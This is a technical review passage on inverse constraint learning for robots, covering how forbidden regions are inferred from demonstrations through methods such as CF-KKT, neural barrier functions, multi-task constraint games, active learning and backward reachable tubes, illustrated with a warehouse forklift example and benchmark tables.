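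When Peng and Billard reran the cheetah test, they found that the plain classifier located the forbidden area as accurately as the other method. The classifier gives a score of 0.5 to states that the expert and the policy visit equally often, and the training program counted that score as a partial violation. The program kept increasing the penalty for violations, which spoiled the policy. When they counted only states scoring below 0.2 as forbidden, the classifier's policy eventually earned as much reward as the other method's. The original comparison measured how well the policy trained, which doesn't reliably show what regions the network ruled out.

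Training is difficult because the network, the policy and the penalty all change together. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth attribute poor results on several benchmarks to this three-level optimisation. Their simplified version performs as well as the three-level method or better.

### Treating the policy's states as unlabelled

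A policy that takes the short aisle also crosses ordinary floor at both ends, so treating its whole trip as a forbidden example mislabels that floor. *Positive-unlabeled learning* instead counts only the demonstrated states as known positives and leaves the policy's states unlabelled.

The 2024 method of Peng and Billard assumes that the demonstrations are a random sample of the permitted states. Every permitted state in the combined data then has the same chance f of coming from a demonstration, so

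P(permitted | state) = P(demonstrated | state) / f

The learner can train a classifier to tell demonstrated states from the policy's states, then count a state as permitted if the classifier scores it above 0.5f. Peng and Billard used a cutoff of 0.2 in two of their three tests, which corresponds to f = 0.4.

Demonstrators go where their task takes them, so they don't sample permitted states at random. Suppose the long aisle is permitted, and the data include 50 states in it from the policy and none from the driver. The formula then gives 0/f, which is zero for any f, and the method classifies the aisle as forbidden when it is only slow. The rule also affects which permitted states the driver visits. The driver has no reason to cross the permitted floor at the entrance to the closed short aisle, but the policy crosses it every time it takes the shortcut.

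In their later paper, Peng and Billard drop the assumption because it "could be unrealistic". Their newer method works as follows:

1. Keep only those of the policy's trajectories that earn more than the matching demonstration.
2. For each state on them, measure the average distance to the nearest one to three demonstrated states.
3. Mark the state as forbidden if that distance exceeds a threshold d_r. Otherwise, leave it out of the training data.
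4. Train the network on the demonstrated states and the marked ones.

With N demonstrated states and M marked states, the loss to minimise in step 4 is

−[Σ ln ζ(demonstrated state) + Σ ln(1 − ζ(marked state))] / (N + M)

A trip through the long aisle earns less reward than the driver's, so step 1 discards it, and the aisle never becomes a forbidden example. The network still scores the aisle, but only by extrapolation.

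Changing the threshold d_r moves the method between the two default conventions. At d_r = 0, nearly every undemonstrated state on a higher-reward trajectory becomes a forbidden example, and Peng and Billard say that the network then classifies nearly any unvisited state as forbidden, which is close to default-unsafe. If d_r is larger than any distance in the data, there are no forbidden examples, and the network can classify every state as allowed.

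According to Peng and Billard, d_r expresses the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region, so it acts as a prior. For the cheetah, they set d_r by guessing that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were forbidden. Distance also can't show which part of a shortcut broke the rule. If the site manager has closed only one spot in the middle of the short aisle, the method still marks as forbidden every point on the shortcut that is more than d_r from the driver's route.

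### Safe behaviour from an inaccurate map

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target in three dimensions without touching some tall cylinders. The network learned from ten demonstrations, and the researchers compared two ways of controlling the arm:

| Measure | Reinforcement learning | Direct adjustment of the arm's velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the forbidden space that the network found | 94.2% | 99.9% |
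| Share of the space marked as forbidden that really was | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| Steps on which the arm broke the rule | 0.47% | 0.15% |

More than half of the space that the network ruled out was permitted. The arm hardly ever broke the rule, so its safety record did not reveal these errors. They would matter if the arm's next target lay in space that the network had wrongly ruled out.

The method did better at learning a speed limit from 30 demonstrations. The overlap between the learned and true forbidden sets averaged 87% of their combined size, compared with 77% for Anwar and colleagues' method. Its policies broke the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for theirs.

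### CF-KKT: forbidden examples without a policy that breaks the rules

A policy that collects suspect states in the real world may break the rules while doing so. Zhang and colleagues' system, CF-KKT (Counterfactual KKT), avoids this by taking its forbidden examples from simulated 24-step detours that would earn more reward than the demonstrations.

The letters KKT stand for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, who gave their names to a set of conditions that the best permitted choice normally satisfies. Suppose a forklift keeps exactly three metres from a wall, although moving closer would shorten the trip. In plain terms, the conditions are:

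- The path obeys the rule.
- Wherever a small change of course would earn more, a boundary blocks that change.
- A boundary can block a change only where the path touches it.

If the forklift's path satisfies the conditions, the edge of a forbidden strip must run along it, three metres from the wall. If the forklift instead takes the shortest possible route, the conditions hold without any boundary, so the path is no evidence about the floor on either side.

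CF-KKT penalises the network for violating these conditions on the demonstrations. It also pulls the scores of demonstrated states towards the cutoff between permitted and forbidden, which in effect assumes that experts work close to the limits. The exact conditions link each step to the next, but training on them failed numerically, so Zhang and colleagues use an approximation that treats each step separately.

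They compared CF-KKT with two methods that learn from fixed recordings. One was ICSDICE, and the other was SMODICE, an imitation method they adapted to produce a constraint. The table shows the average number of steps out of 1,000 on which a simulated robot broke a hidden rule.

| Robot and rule | ICSDICE | SMODICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, limit on forward speed | 87.5 | 86.8 | 2.8 |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 124.2 | 15.3 |
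| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 82.9 | 17.6 |
| Cheetah, no backing up past a line | 83.0 | 313.1 | 54.3 |
| Walker, limit on forward speed | 170.1 | 37.6 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. SMODICE broke the walker's rule less often but earned much less reward. CF-KKT's constraint network learned from 50,000 expert steps, while the other two methods had another 200,000 steps of mixed behaviour, some of which broke the rules. However, all the final policies used the mixed data, after each network had filtered out the steps it classified as forbidden. "Without unsafe data" therefore applies only to how CF-KKT learned the constraint.

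Both parts of CF-KKT rely on knowing the reward. For the ant with limited joint speeds, violations rose from 15.3 to 89.4 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned estimate. Training the estimate to match the reward's slope as well as its value reduced violations only to 67.0.

### What sets the cutoff?

Zhang and colleagues also trained the network on each source of evidence alone. They then measured how much of the mixed data it classified as permitted:

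| Robot | Truly permitted | Detours only | KKT conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| Cheetah | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With detours alone, all of which count as forbidden, the network classified everything as forbidden. With the KKT conditions alone, it was too permissive for every robot except the cheetah. Combining the two gave more accurate totals, but the network was too strict in all five cases. For the hopper, it must have misclassified at least 46% of the permitted steps as forbidden.

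The network trained only on detours was still the best at ranking states. Given one forbidden and one permitted state, it identified the forbidden one 78% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the full system and 56% for the KKT conditions alone. The detours therefore supplied most of the information about which states were more likely to be forbidden. The balance between the terms in the loss set the cutoff, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the right balance differs between environments. In a simplified version without the main optimality condition, removing the pull towards the cutoff raised the hopper's permitted share from 9% to 45% but changed the ranking only modestly.

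The labels on the detours were mostly right. Depending on the robot, 92% to 100% of the selected detours broke the true rule somewhere, and 75% to 100% of their individual states broke it. But some errors were systematic. For the cheetah, none of the detours broke the rule on the first step, while 83% did on the last. Training on whole detours therefore also pushes the network towards classifying permitted states as forbidden when they lead towards a violation.

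### Neural barrier functions

A robot also has to avoid states from which it can no longer obey the rules. A forklift one metre from a forbidden zone may be on permitted floor but moving too fast to stop. A *control barrier function* B deals with this by giving every state a number, which is positive in the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. From any safe state, the robot must have an action that satisfies

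rate of change of B ≥ −αB

where α is a positive constant. Suppose a vehicle can change speed instantly, B is its distance in metres from the forbidden zone, and α is 0.5 per second. It may approach at up to 5 m/s from ten metres away, at 0.5 m/s from one metre away, and not at all at the edge. A *safety filter* checks each action the robot is about to take and, if it fails the condition, substitutes the closest action that passes.

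A *neural barrier function* is a network trained to behave this way, usually from states labelled safe or unsafe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) gets the labels from demonstrations. The method starts with a controller that pursues the task but ignores safety, and trains a constraint network to tell the controller's filtered trajectories from the expert's. The constraint network then labels a new set of simulated states, and the barrier function is trained on those labels.

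They compared the result with a barrier function trained on true labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that labels the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that ended in a violation, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| Simulated task | Inferred labels | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot going round a circular obstacle | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 | 0 / 9.8 |
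| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Car going round a square obstacle | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadrotor staying off the ground | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0 |

Inferred labels were nearly as good as true ones for the pendulum and the car but much worse for the quadrotor. A slower form of training cut the quadrotor's violations to 9.3%. ROCBF doesn't use the expert's goal, so it can't distinguish an edge that the expert avoided from one where the recorded area ended.

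The experts' routes were concentrated around the obstacle, and the constraint network still made the same mistake of classifying the open floor further out as forbidden. Yang and Sibai had expected this. They also found that performance depended heavily on the score at which a state counts as unsafe, and they suggest choosing that score on validation data. Choosing it to minimise violations requires someone who can already recognise a violation.

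In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) train a barrier function B and a policy together. They label every state the expert visits as safe and every state the policy visits as unsafe, which they call a simplifying assumption. They also discourage steep changes in B, which gives some control over how it extrapolates to unvisited states. For example, if B is at least 1 at a demonstrated position and changes by at most 0.5 per metre, it must be positive at every position less than two metres away, so those positions count as safe even if no one visited them.

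In one test, the researchers simulated a floor with no obstacles. The method drew a boundary around the expert's path and classified everything outside it as unsafe. This was the result they wanted, because for this test they had defined "unsafe" as absent from the expert's data. If the classification had been used to infer where obstacles were, it would have been wrong everywhere outside the boundary.

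Such caution can be deliberate. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) train a filter to keep a machine away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones, because the filter would be unreliable in unfamiliar states. That unreliability is a reason to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe by default, even if they are probably permitted.

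### Can the network report that it doesn't know?

Uncertainty due to a lack of data is called *epistemic uncertainty*. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe its effect on constraint inference as a critical open problem. A single score can't represent it, because 0.5 might mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none.

The network of Subramanian and colleagues outputs two numbers that define a *Beta distribution*, a spread of possible values for the probability that a trajectory is safe. The outputs 9 and 1 give an average of 90%, and so do 90 and 10, but the second pair represents much more evidence. A user who wants to be 95% sure of not overestimating the probability would use 72% in the first case and about 85% in the second. Subramanian and colleagues let users ask for more confidence because the average constraint may be less strict than the true one.

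But a network also produces those two numbers, and must extrapolate them for trajectories unlike its training data. It could assign high confidence to its classification of the sealed room just because of the room's position. Training several networks from different random starting points provides a partial check. Over eight runs with the same 30 demonstrations of the speed limit, the accuracy of Anwar and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. If runs disagree about a state, at least one must be wrong, but they may agree only because they extrapolate in the same way.

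Epistemic uncertainty can also shrink without new evidence about the rules. If a policy makes 10,000 simulated trips through the long aisle, the network has plenty of data there and can classify the aisle with high confidence as a place where the policy goes and the driver doesn't, but the trips provide no evidence about why the driver stays away.

The networks' classifications are most reliable close to the demonstrations, where the robot can tell from a known reward what the expert gave up. Far from all data, a network's score should not be treated as a probability. The robot would do better to record how far each state is from the nearest training example and, beyond a chosen distance, replace the score with a prior such as the 10% for the long aisle. It can then weigh that probability against the stakes before entering the state.

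## Can more varied demonstrations separate the forbidden from the irrelevant?

The forklift driver's trips to the packing table provide almost no evidence about whether the long aisle is forbidden, because a driver on that job would rarely use it even if it were allowed. The aisle might be the best route for another job.

Suppose the site opens a returns desk near the far end of the long aisle. A trip there is worth −3 by the long aisle and −6 by the middle aisle, and the site manager has confirmed that the short aisle is closed. If the long aisle is permitted, a Boltzmann driver takes it on 95.3% of trips to the returns desk, but on only 1.8% of trips to the packing table. In the table of results, the prior probability that the long aisle is forbidden is again 10%.

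| What the learner observes | Likelihood ratio for a rule against the long aisle | Probability that it is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3 packing trips that avoid the aisle | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| 100 packing trips that avoid it | 6.1 | 41% |
| 1 returns trip that avoids it | 21 | 70% |
| 2 returns trips that avoid it | 445 | 98% |
| 1 returns trip that uses it | 0 | 0% |

If the aisle is open, the driver will probably show this by using it on the first returns trip. If the driver takes the middle aisle instead, that one trip is as strong evidence of a rule as 168 packing trips. A driver is much more likely to enter an open aisle on a returns trip than on a packing trip, so each returns trip that avoids it multiplies the likelihood ratio by 21, compared with 1.018 for a packing trip.

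A new job also reduces the problem of habit. A driver who has gone to the packing table a hundred times may take the middle aisle without thinking, but has to choose a route to a new destination.

Jobs with higher stakes can help distinguish a rule from a dislike. In the earlier example of a rough floor in the short aisle, after three packing trips there was a 20% chance of a rule and a 76% chance that the driver merely had a dislike of the floor worth six points. If the short aisle would save 12 points over the only alternative on another job, a driver with that dislike would use it on 99.8% of trips. If the driver still goes the other way, the probability of a rule rises from 20% to 99%. Reaching 99% with packing trips alone would have taken hundreds more of them. A dislike worth more than 12 points could still explain the detour, so the learner needs some idea of how strong dislikes can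 be.

All of this assumes that the same rules apply to every job. If the returns driver carries empty pallets along an aisle whose floor can't bear a loaded truck, the learner will treat the aisle as permitted even for a loaded robot, which would fall through the floor. The learner can avoid this mistake only if its description of a state includes the load.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

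Kim and colleagues built a method for learning from several tasks that share one set of rules. It starts from a version for a single task, which they describe as a game between two players. The *policy player* tries to earn as much reward as possible without breaking the current constraint more than the expert does. The *constraint player* looks for a constraint that the policy player breaks and the expert respects. The game repeats two steps:

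1. Train a policy to maximise reward, with the expert's own total cost under the current constraint as its limit.
2. Choose the constraint with the largest difference between the cost of all the policies so far and the cost of the expert. A penalty keeps the choice from changing too abruptly.

At the end, the learner keeps the constraint that performs best on validation data. Step 2 counts all earlier policies, so a shortcut remains evidence even after the policy stops taking it. This should limit the "constraint forgetting" that Peng and Billard observed.

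Kim and colleagues prove that at least one constraint from the game leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the expert. That policy breaks the true rules at most slightly more than the expert does, and the excess shrinks as the game goes on. The expert doesn't have to be optimal for the proof to hold. But the proof doesn't show that the learned constraint is the true one, so the guarantee covers only the demonstrated task.

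With only one task, the constraint player tends to forbid too much. Training usually rewards a policy for some randomness, so the policy has at least a small chance of visiting every reachable state. For example, it might take the long aisle on 1.8% of packing trips. The driver never does, so forbidding the aisle increases the difference in step 2. The same is true of every other reachable place the driver didn't visit, so the resulting constraint forbids "all untaken" behaviour, whether or not it is safe.

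The multi-task version trains one policy per task but chooses a single constraint for all of them, using the sum of the differences. It considers only constraints that every expert satisfies. A single trip down the long aisle to handle returns would therefore rule out a ban on that aisle, even though the packing driver never goes there. Yang and Sibai used this method to label states for their barrier functions.

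### Limits with a simple form

A single task can be enough if the constraint has a simple form. Kim and colleagues simulated a four-legged "ant" robot that earned reward for moving to the right. It had to keep its speed at or below 0.75 in one test, and in another its coordinates had to satisfy 0.5x − y ≤ 0, which kept it on one side of a sloping line. The learner had 20 expert trajectories and knew that the constraint was a linear function of speed or position.

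After ten rounds, the learned limits differed from the true ones by 0.006 for speed and less than 0.001 for position. The reward pushed the ant against each limit, so the expert's behaviour showed where the limit was. A linear constraint also has to forbid everything on one side of a line and permit everything on the other, so it can't forbid everything that the expert left undone.

Kim and colleagues also tried an adapted version of Chou and colleagues' method, which had errors of 0.246 for speed and 0.311 for position. They replaced its integer program with a regression, and its hit-and-run sampling with reinforcement learning because the trajectories had over 1,000 steps. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of repeated rounds more than any weakness of the original method on small problems.

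When the researchers added random noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer found the exact limits. Its policies still earned more than the noisy expert and were just as safe.

### Ten routes through a maze

In the multi-task test, the ant's maze had two starting points on the left and ten goals on the right. The ant could walk through the walls, but every step inside one counted as a violation. The learner represented the constraint with a neural network, which could represent walls of almost any shape, and never had access to the real maze.

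A network trained on one task marked the real corridors of other tasks as walls. These false walls would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. The expert had taken one route, so the data did not distinguish an unused corridor from a wall.

Training ten separate networks and combining their maps didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried taking the highest score for each place, which keeps every spurious wall from any of the maps. They also tried averaging the scores, but most of the networks can still score a corridor as a wall if only one or two experts needed it. A single network trained on all ten tasks together did roughly recover the maze.

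The policies matched the experts' reward and safety on all ten tasks after a single round, well before the map was accurate. As with the robot arm in Peng and Billard's test, good behaviour on the training tasks was weak evidence that the map was accurate. The joint network had trained on all ten tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure how well it would do on a new one.

### When do the demonstrations determine the constraint?

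Kim and colleagues give a condition under which enough tasks would identify the constraint exactly. They describe each expert's policy by how often it takes each action in each state. On a nine-by-nine grid with eight moves, that takes up to 648 numbers, so each policy is a point in a space with up to 648 dimensions. A limit on a weighted sum of these numbers separates safe policies from unsafe ones with a flat boundary, as a line divides a sheet of paper. Two points determine a line, and by the same reasoning Kim and colleagues count one expert policy for every state-action pair to determine the boundary, or up to 648 for the grid.

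Each expert must also be optimal and must be limited by the constraint, meaning that the expert could earn more reward if it were lifted. No expert's policy may be a mixture of the others' policies. Someone who drives only to the packing table and someone who works on the far side of the building might both be optimal, but if no rule reduces the second driver's reward, that driver doesn't help to locate the boundary. Kim and colleagues call these assumptions "quite strong".

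The result also requires the experts' policies to lie in the interior of the set of possible policies, so each expert must sometimes take every action available in every reachable state. This excludes most of the rules discussed so far, because an expert who obeys an outright ban never enters the forbidden place. The result therefore suits rules that limit how often something happens, such as the ones CoCoRL learns, better than strict prohibitions.

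Kim and colleagues argue that a robot doesn't need to identify the constraints exactly, since it may never have a reason to visit much of the space. Their weaker guarantee covers average results on tasks from the same distribution. The number of tasks it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible constraints, but it can still be large. Suppose any set of cells on a 100-cell floor might be forbidden, and the learner wants to estimate, for every such set, how much more time its policies spend there than the experts do. With the constants in the proof, about 14,600 tasks are enough to bring every estimate within 10% of the length of a run, with 95% confidence. The maze test used ten tasks, but the researchers had chosen goals that covered the maze's whole right-hand side.

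### Different tastes, same destination

Demonstrators can also differ in what they like. Shah and colleagues tested their method, MOCI (Multi-Objective Constraint Inference), on trips by two groups, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks. MOCI estimates each group's preferences separately and uses a greedy likelihood search to find tiles forbidden to both.

Demonstrators with different tastes help if one group would have wanted to enter the tile. Suppose rock-lovers would enter a tile on 30% of their trips if it were permitted, and grass-lovers on only 1%. If ten trips of each kind all miss the tile, the likelihood ratio for a prohibition is 39, compared with only 1.2 if 20 grass-lovers' trips miss it.

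But all 20 trips in the experiment went from the top-left corner of the six-by-six grid to the bottom-right. MOCI therefore marked as forbidden both the water and some permitted tiles that neither group had any reason to visit, an error Shah and colleagues attribute to limited coverage. Adding a third traveller with a different destination would probably have helped more than adding ten more trips by the first two groups.

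That example seems to have been worse than usual. Over 50 repetitions, MOCI found 95.5% of the forbidden tiles on average, and its false prohibition rate was 2.1%, or less than one tile on a grid of 36. Still, about 13% of the tiles it marked as forbidden were permitted. In other tests, false prohibitions were most common with a single demonstration. They became slightly more common when the grid grew from 25 to 100 tiles while the number of trips stayed at 20, so the trips covered a smaller share of the grid.

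On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's maps had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. Separate preferences probably explain little of this gap, since a version with only one set of preferences also had an error of 0.027 in the 50 repetitions.

### Choosing the next demonstration

In these experiments, the learner had to use whatever demonstrations it received, but with active learning it can request the ones it needs. In the warehouse, it can calculate how likely a trip is to settle whether the long aisle is open before asking for that trip. With a 90% chance that the aisle is open, a packing trip has a 1.6% chance of showing that it is, and a returns trip has an 86% chance. Asking the driver to fetch a box that is accessible only from the long aisle would be better still, because the driver would have to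 either go in or refuse. However, most methods can learn only from completed trips, so they couldn't use a refusal.

Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed using a Bayesian posterior to choose such requests. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) have the learner choose where to explore so that it can estimate the environment's dynamics and the expert's policy. Their method forbids an action only if the expert never took it and it had a higher expected reward than the expert's choice.

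*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents GP-ACL, a method that chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration. It represents the constraint as an unknown function that is positive in forbidden places, negative in permitted ones, and zero on the boundary. It estimates this function with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Usually, nearby points tend to have similar values. The process gives a best estimate at every point, along with an uncertainty that is small near the data and grows further away.

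The data come from places where a demonstration presses against the boundary. Qiu and colleagues assume that demonstrators keep their paths short and that no small permitted change would improve them. If a path bends where nothing known to the learner requires it to, the unknown boundary must be there. The direction of the bend also shows which way the boundary faces. The method then repeats these steps:

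1. Fit the Gaussian process to the boundary points and directions found so far.
2. Draw several plausible constraint functions from it.
3. On the boundary of each function, find the point where the process is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted path between them is likely to touch the boundary there.
5. Collect the new demonstrations and add them to the data.

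The best positions for the start and goal depend on whether the obstacle bulges outwards or curves inwards at that point. Because the shape is unknown, the learner requests a pair for each case. It also tries to keep both endpoints out of forbidden territory, but the required probability of being permitted was only 55% for most endpoints and 30% for some. Such a low threshold is harmless in simulation, but a human demonstrator would have to turn down some of the requests.

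The researchers compared GP-ACL with a learner that picked starts and goals at random. The table shows the share of test positions that each method classified correctly.

| Simulated machine | Number of obstacle shapes | Chosen starts and goals | Random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass on a plane | 4 | 97.6–99.6% | 96.5–99.0% |
| Steered robot on a plane | 3 | 99.6–100% | 94.9–99.1% |
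| Point mass in three dimensions | 1 | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Quadcopter | 1 | 99.2% | 94.2% |

For the quadcopter, choosing the tasks rather than drawing them at random reduced the share of misclassified positions from 5.8% to 0.8%. But the learner given random tasks already classified at least 94% of positions correctly in every test, so varied starts and goals accounted for most of the accuracy even when chosen at random. With the steered robot, GP-ACL helped most near the edges of obstacles. Qiu and colleagues also tested a seven-jointed arm, in simulation and on hardware, and report fewer errors than with random tasks. They give no accuracy figures for the arm because the space of joint positions is too large to sample well.

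A program generated the simulated demonstrations by finding short paths around the true obstacle. A human demonstrator would take less efficient routes and might not know the rules in places they had never gone for a job. A driver who has never heard that the floor in the long aisle is weak could drive onto it when asked to make a returns trip.

### What no choice of task can settle

GP-ACL correctly classified the insides of obstacles, although no demonstration went there. This worked because a Gaussian process assumes that nearby points are similar, which was true for these obstacles. The demonstrations contain no evidence about the deep interior, whichever tasks the learner chooses.

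The limit that Chou and colleagues proved holds for every task, because a rule against only the outer shell of a forbidden region would explain every detour around it. Even asking a driver to deliver something to the middle of the circular zone wouldn't help, because the driver would have to refuse whether the rule covered the whole circle or only the outer metre. To tell which rule applied, the learner would need a trip that began inside the zone or someone who could state the rule.

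Parts of the shell can also stay undecided if every demonstrator minimises distance. This happened near the long straight edges of the U-shaped obstacle, where Chou and colleagues found that no shortcut from any start to any goal entered the forbidden ground at only one point. The last two cells on their five-by-five grid stayed undecided for a similar reason.

Changing the reward can settle some of these cases. Both undecided cells on the grid are next to permitted cells. If an optimal traveller passed up a large bonus for stepping into one of them and back out, that would prove the cell is forbidden. A learner that can vary what demonstrators want can therefore find out more than one that can vary only where they start and finish, as long as it knows how much they value the bonus.

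No such bonus would work for the middle of a forbidden zone, because every route there crosses the shell. This gap in a robot's knowledge is harmless if the robot starts on permitted ground, moves as the demonstrators did, and knows that the whole shell is forbidden.

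## Does an inferred prohibition carry over to other machines and tasks?

Demonstrators avoid dangerous places and also situations in which they could no longer escape danger. Those situations depend on the machine, and a robot may brake harder, turn more slowly or fit through narrower gaps than the demonstrator's machine.

Suppose the warehouse has a loading dock with an open edge, and a vehicle drives straight towards it along a lane too narrow to turn in. The vehicle needs v²/(2a) metres to stop from speed v with maximum deceleration a.

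| Vehicle | Maximum braking | Stopping distance at 2 m/s | Stopping distance at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light robot | 2 m/s² | 1 m | 4 m |
| Loaded truck | 1 m/s² | 2 m | 8 m |

A loaded truck travelling at 4 m/s six metres from the edge is still on solid floor, but the driver can no longer keep it from going over. A careful driver never gets into that state, so it is missing from the demonstrations, just as the drop is.

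### Failure sets and backward reachable tubes

Control theorists call the states where failure has already happened the *failure set*. At the dock, it contains every position past the edge. The *backward reachable tube* contains every state from which failure is inevitable, which for the truck means every state where the distance to the edge is less than v²/2.

The full definition allows for disturbances, such as wind or a slippery floor. A state is safe if the machine can stay out of the failure set forever, even under the worst disturbance within set limits. The tube contains all the other states. It always includes the failure set, and it grows as the machine's control gets weaker. Barrier functions are one way to keep a machine out of the tube.

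*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that safe demonstrations can't distinguish a rule against the failure set from a rule against the whole tube. Anyone who enters the tube is bound to fail, so a driver who avoids failure also avoids the tube. Both rules therefore permit the same behaviour, as does any rule in between, such as one against coming within half the stopping distance. The likelihood ratio between any two of these rules is 1, however many trips the driver makes.

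This reasoning requires runs that last long enough for the failure to happen, because a recording that stops a metre before the edge could end inside the tube. The reasoning also assumes the worst-case disturbance, so a driver who counts on a milder one might enter the tube and get out again.

### Why a classifier selects the tube

If the demonstrations fit all of these rules equally well, the method determines which one the learner returns. Qadri and colleagues analyse a learner that trains a policy with no constraints, then trains a classifier to tell that policy's states from the expert's. The best possible score for a state is

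ln(how often the policy visits it / how often the expert visits it)

The score is infinite at any state that the policy visits but the expert never does. Qadri and colleagues assume that the policy visits every state and that the expert eventually visits every safe one. Under these assumptions, the states with infinite scores are the tube.

This is the trivial solution again, and it is right only if the expert visits every safe state. Many varied tasks make this assumption more realistic, but with only a few packing trips, the long aisle would also get an infinite score. If neither the policy nor the expert can reach a state, the score is the logarithm of zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the theorem doesn't apply to the sealed room. A learner that prefers small sets of constraints might instead return the failure set, or only its edge.

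In theory, the rule that Zhang and colleagues use to select higher-reward detours would pick out those that enter the failure set itself. It credits each detour with the value of the best permitted continuation from where the detour ends. If no such continuation exists, the detour's value is minus infinity, so it can't qualify just by speeding towards the edge. But calculating that value requires knowing the constraint, so in practice the researchers estimate the value from the expert's runs. Those runs contain no doomed states, so the estimate may be far too high for a detour that ends in one.

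### Two cars and one obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested their argument on two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle. Both had a base forward speed of 0.6. The controls could change this speed by up to 1.5 in the agile car and 0.7 in the clumsy one, and the same limits applied to their turning rates. Disturbances could push either car by up to 0.6 along each axis.

The agile car can reverse at 0.9, which is faster than any disturbance can push it, so it can back away even when facing the obstacle. The clumsy car can reverse at only 0.1, so it has to keep its distance.

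The researchers collected about 200 demonstrations for each car and learned a constraint with the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues. They compared the results with tubes that a standard solver computed on a grid of eight million states. Each learned region resembled its own car's tube, which was little more than the obstacle for the agile car and clearly larger for the clumsy one. The networks misclassified some states, which Qadri and colleagues attribute to gaps in the demonstrations. They also point out that most earlier experiments used agile machines, which gave the impression that these methods recover the failure set.

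### Giving the constraint to another machine

On the demonstrator's own machine, the tube can be more useful than the failure set. A program that learns by trial and error, given only the location of the edge, is penalised after it goes over and must then trace the penalty back to its failure to brake several metres earlier. With the tube, the penalty can come as soon as the program makes that mistake. Qadri and colleagues argue that this should reduce the number of trials a program needs, but they don't measure the effect.

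For a more agile machine, the learned set is too strict. If the demonstrations came from the loaded truck, the set rules out travelling at 4 m/s within eight metres of the edge. The light robot can stop from that speed in four metres, so the set wrongly forbids it from travelling at 4 m/s between four and eight metres from the edge. If every route to the robot's goal crosses the learned set, the robot won't find a route.

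For a clumsier machine, the result depends on how it uses the forbidden set. Suppose the set was learned from the light robot's demonstrations, and the truck only checks whether its current state is in it. The state six metres from the edge at 4 m/s isn't in the set, so the truck carries on and goes over. If the truck instead plans its whole run with a correct model of its own brakes, it finds that it can't stay out of the set from that state, so it brakes earlier.

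Qadri and colleagues agree that such a plan works well if the demonstrator's machine was so agile that its tube was just the failure set. They argue that the plan would be too cautious if that machine was only moderately agile, but this seems to be a mistake. They assume that the moderate machine's tube lies inside the clumsy machine's tube, so a clumsy machine that avoids failure already avoids the moderate machine's tube, and the learned set adds no further restriction. In the dock example, a truck moving at 4 m/s must start braking eight metres away whether it is avoiding the robot's tube or only the edge.

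Two machines may also differ so that neither one's tube contains the other's. For example, one may brake better while the other turns better. The learned set can then be too strict in some places and too lax in others.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a set of forbidden states from each of several machines and keeping only the states common to all the sets. For the truck and the robot at 4 m/s, only the last four metres remain forbidden. Adding more agile machines would bring the result closer to the failure set, and a planner could then allow for the stopping distance of whichever vehicle it controls.

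Another option is to describe states only by features that don't depend on the machine. Anwar and colleagues used their simulated ant to learn a rule against backing up past a line, then applied the rule to an ant with two disabled legs and to a point-shaped robot that had to travel in a circle. For the point robot, they trained the network on position alone. Both machines performed at expert level. With constraints from two comparison methods, the machines never broke the rule but earned less reward than machines that ignored it, which suggests that those constraints forbade too much. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the test with a method that did slightly better than Anwar and colleagues' method.

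Those tests used a simple limit on position. Rules about the order of events seem harder to transfer. In the tests for *ILCL* (2025), a method that learns such rules, nearly all the comparison methods had violation rates above 85.9% in new environments.

### Places that only the robot can enter

Suppose the warehouse has no short aisle but has a gap between two racks that would make a trip worth −2. The robot fits through the gap, but the forklift is too wide. For the forklift driver, the gap is as unreachable as the sealed room, so three trips that avoid it give a likelihood ratio of 1. If the learner mistakenly uses the robot's width in its nominal model, it calculates an entry probability of 0.879 and a ratio of 563, and it mistakes the forklift's width limit for a prohibition. The nominal model has to describe the demonstrator's machine, even though the robot will plan its own trips with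 a model of itself.

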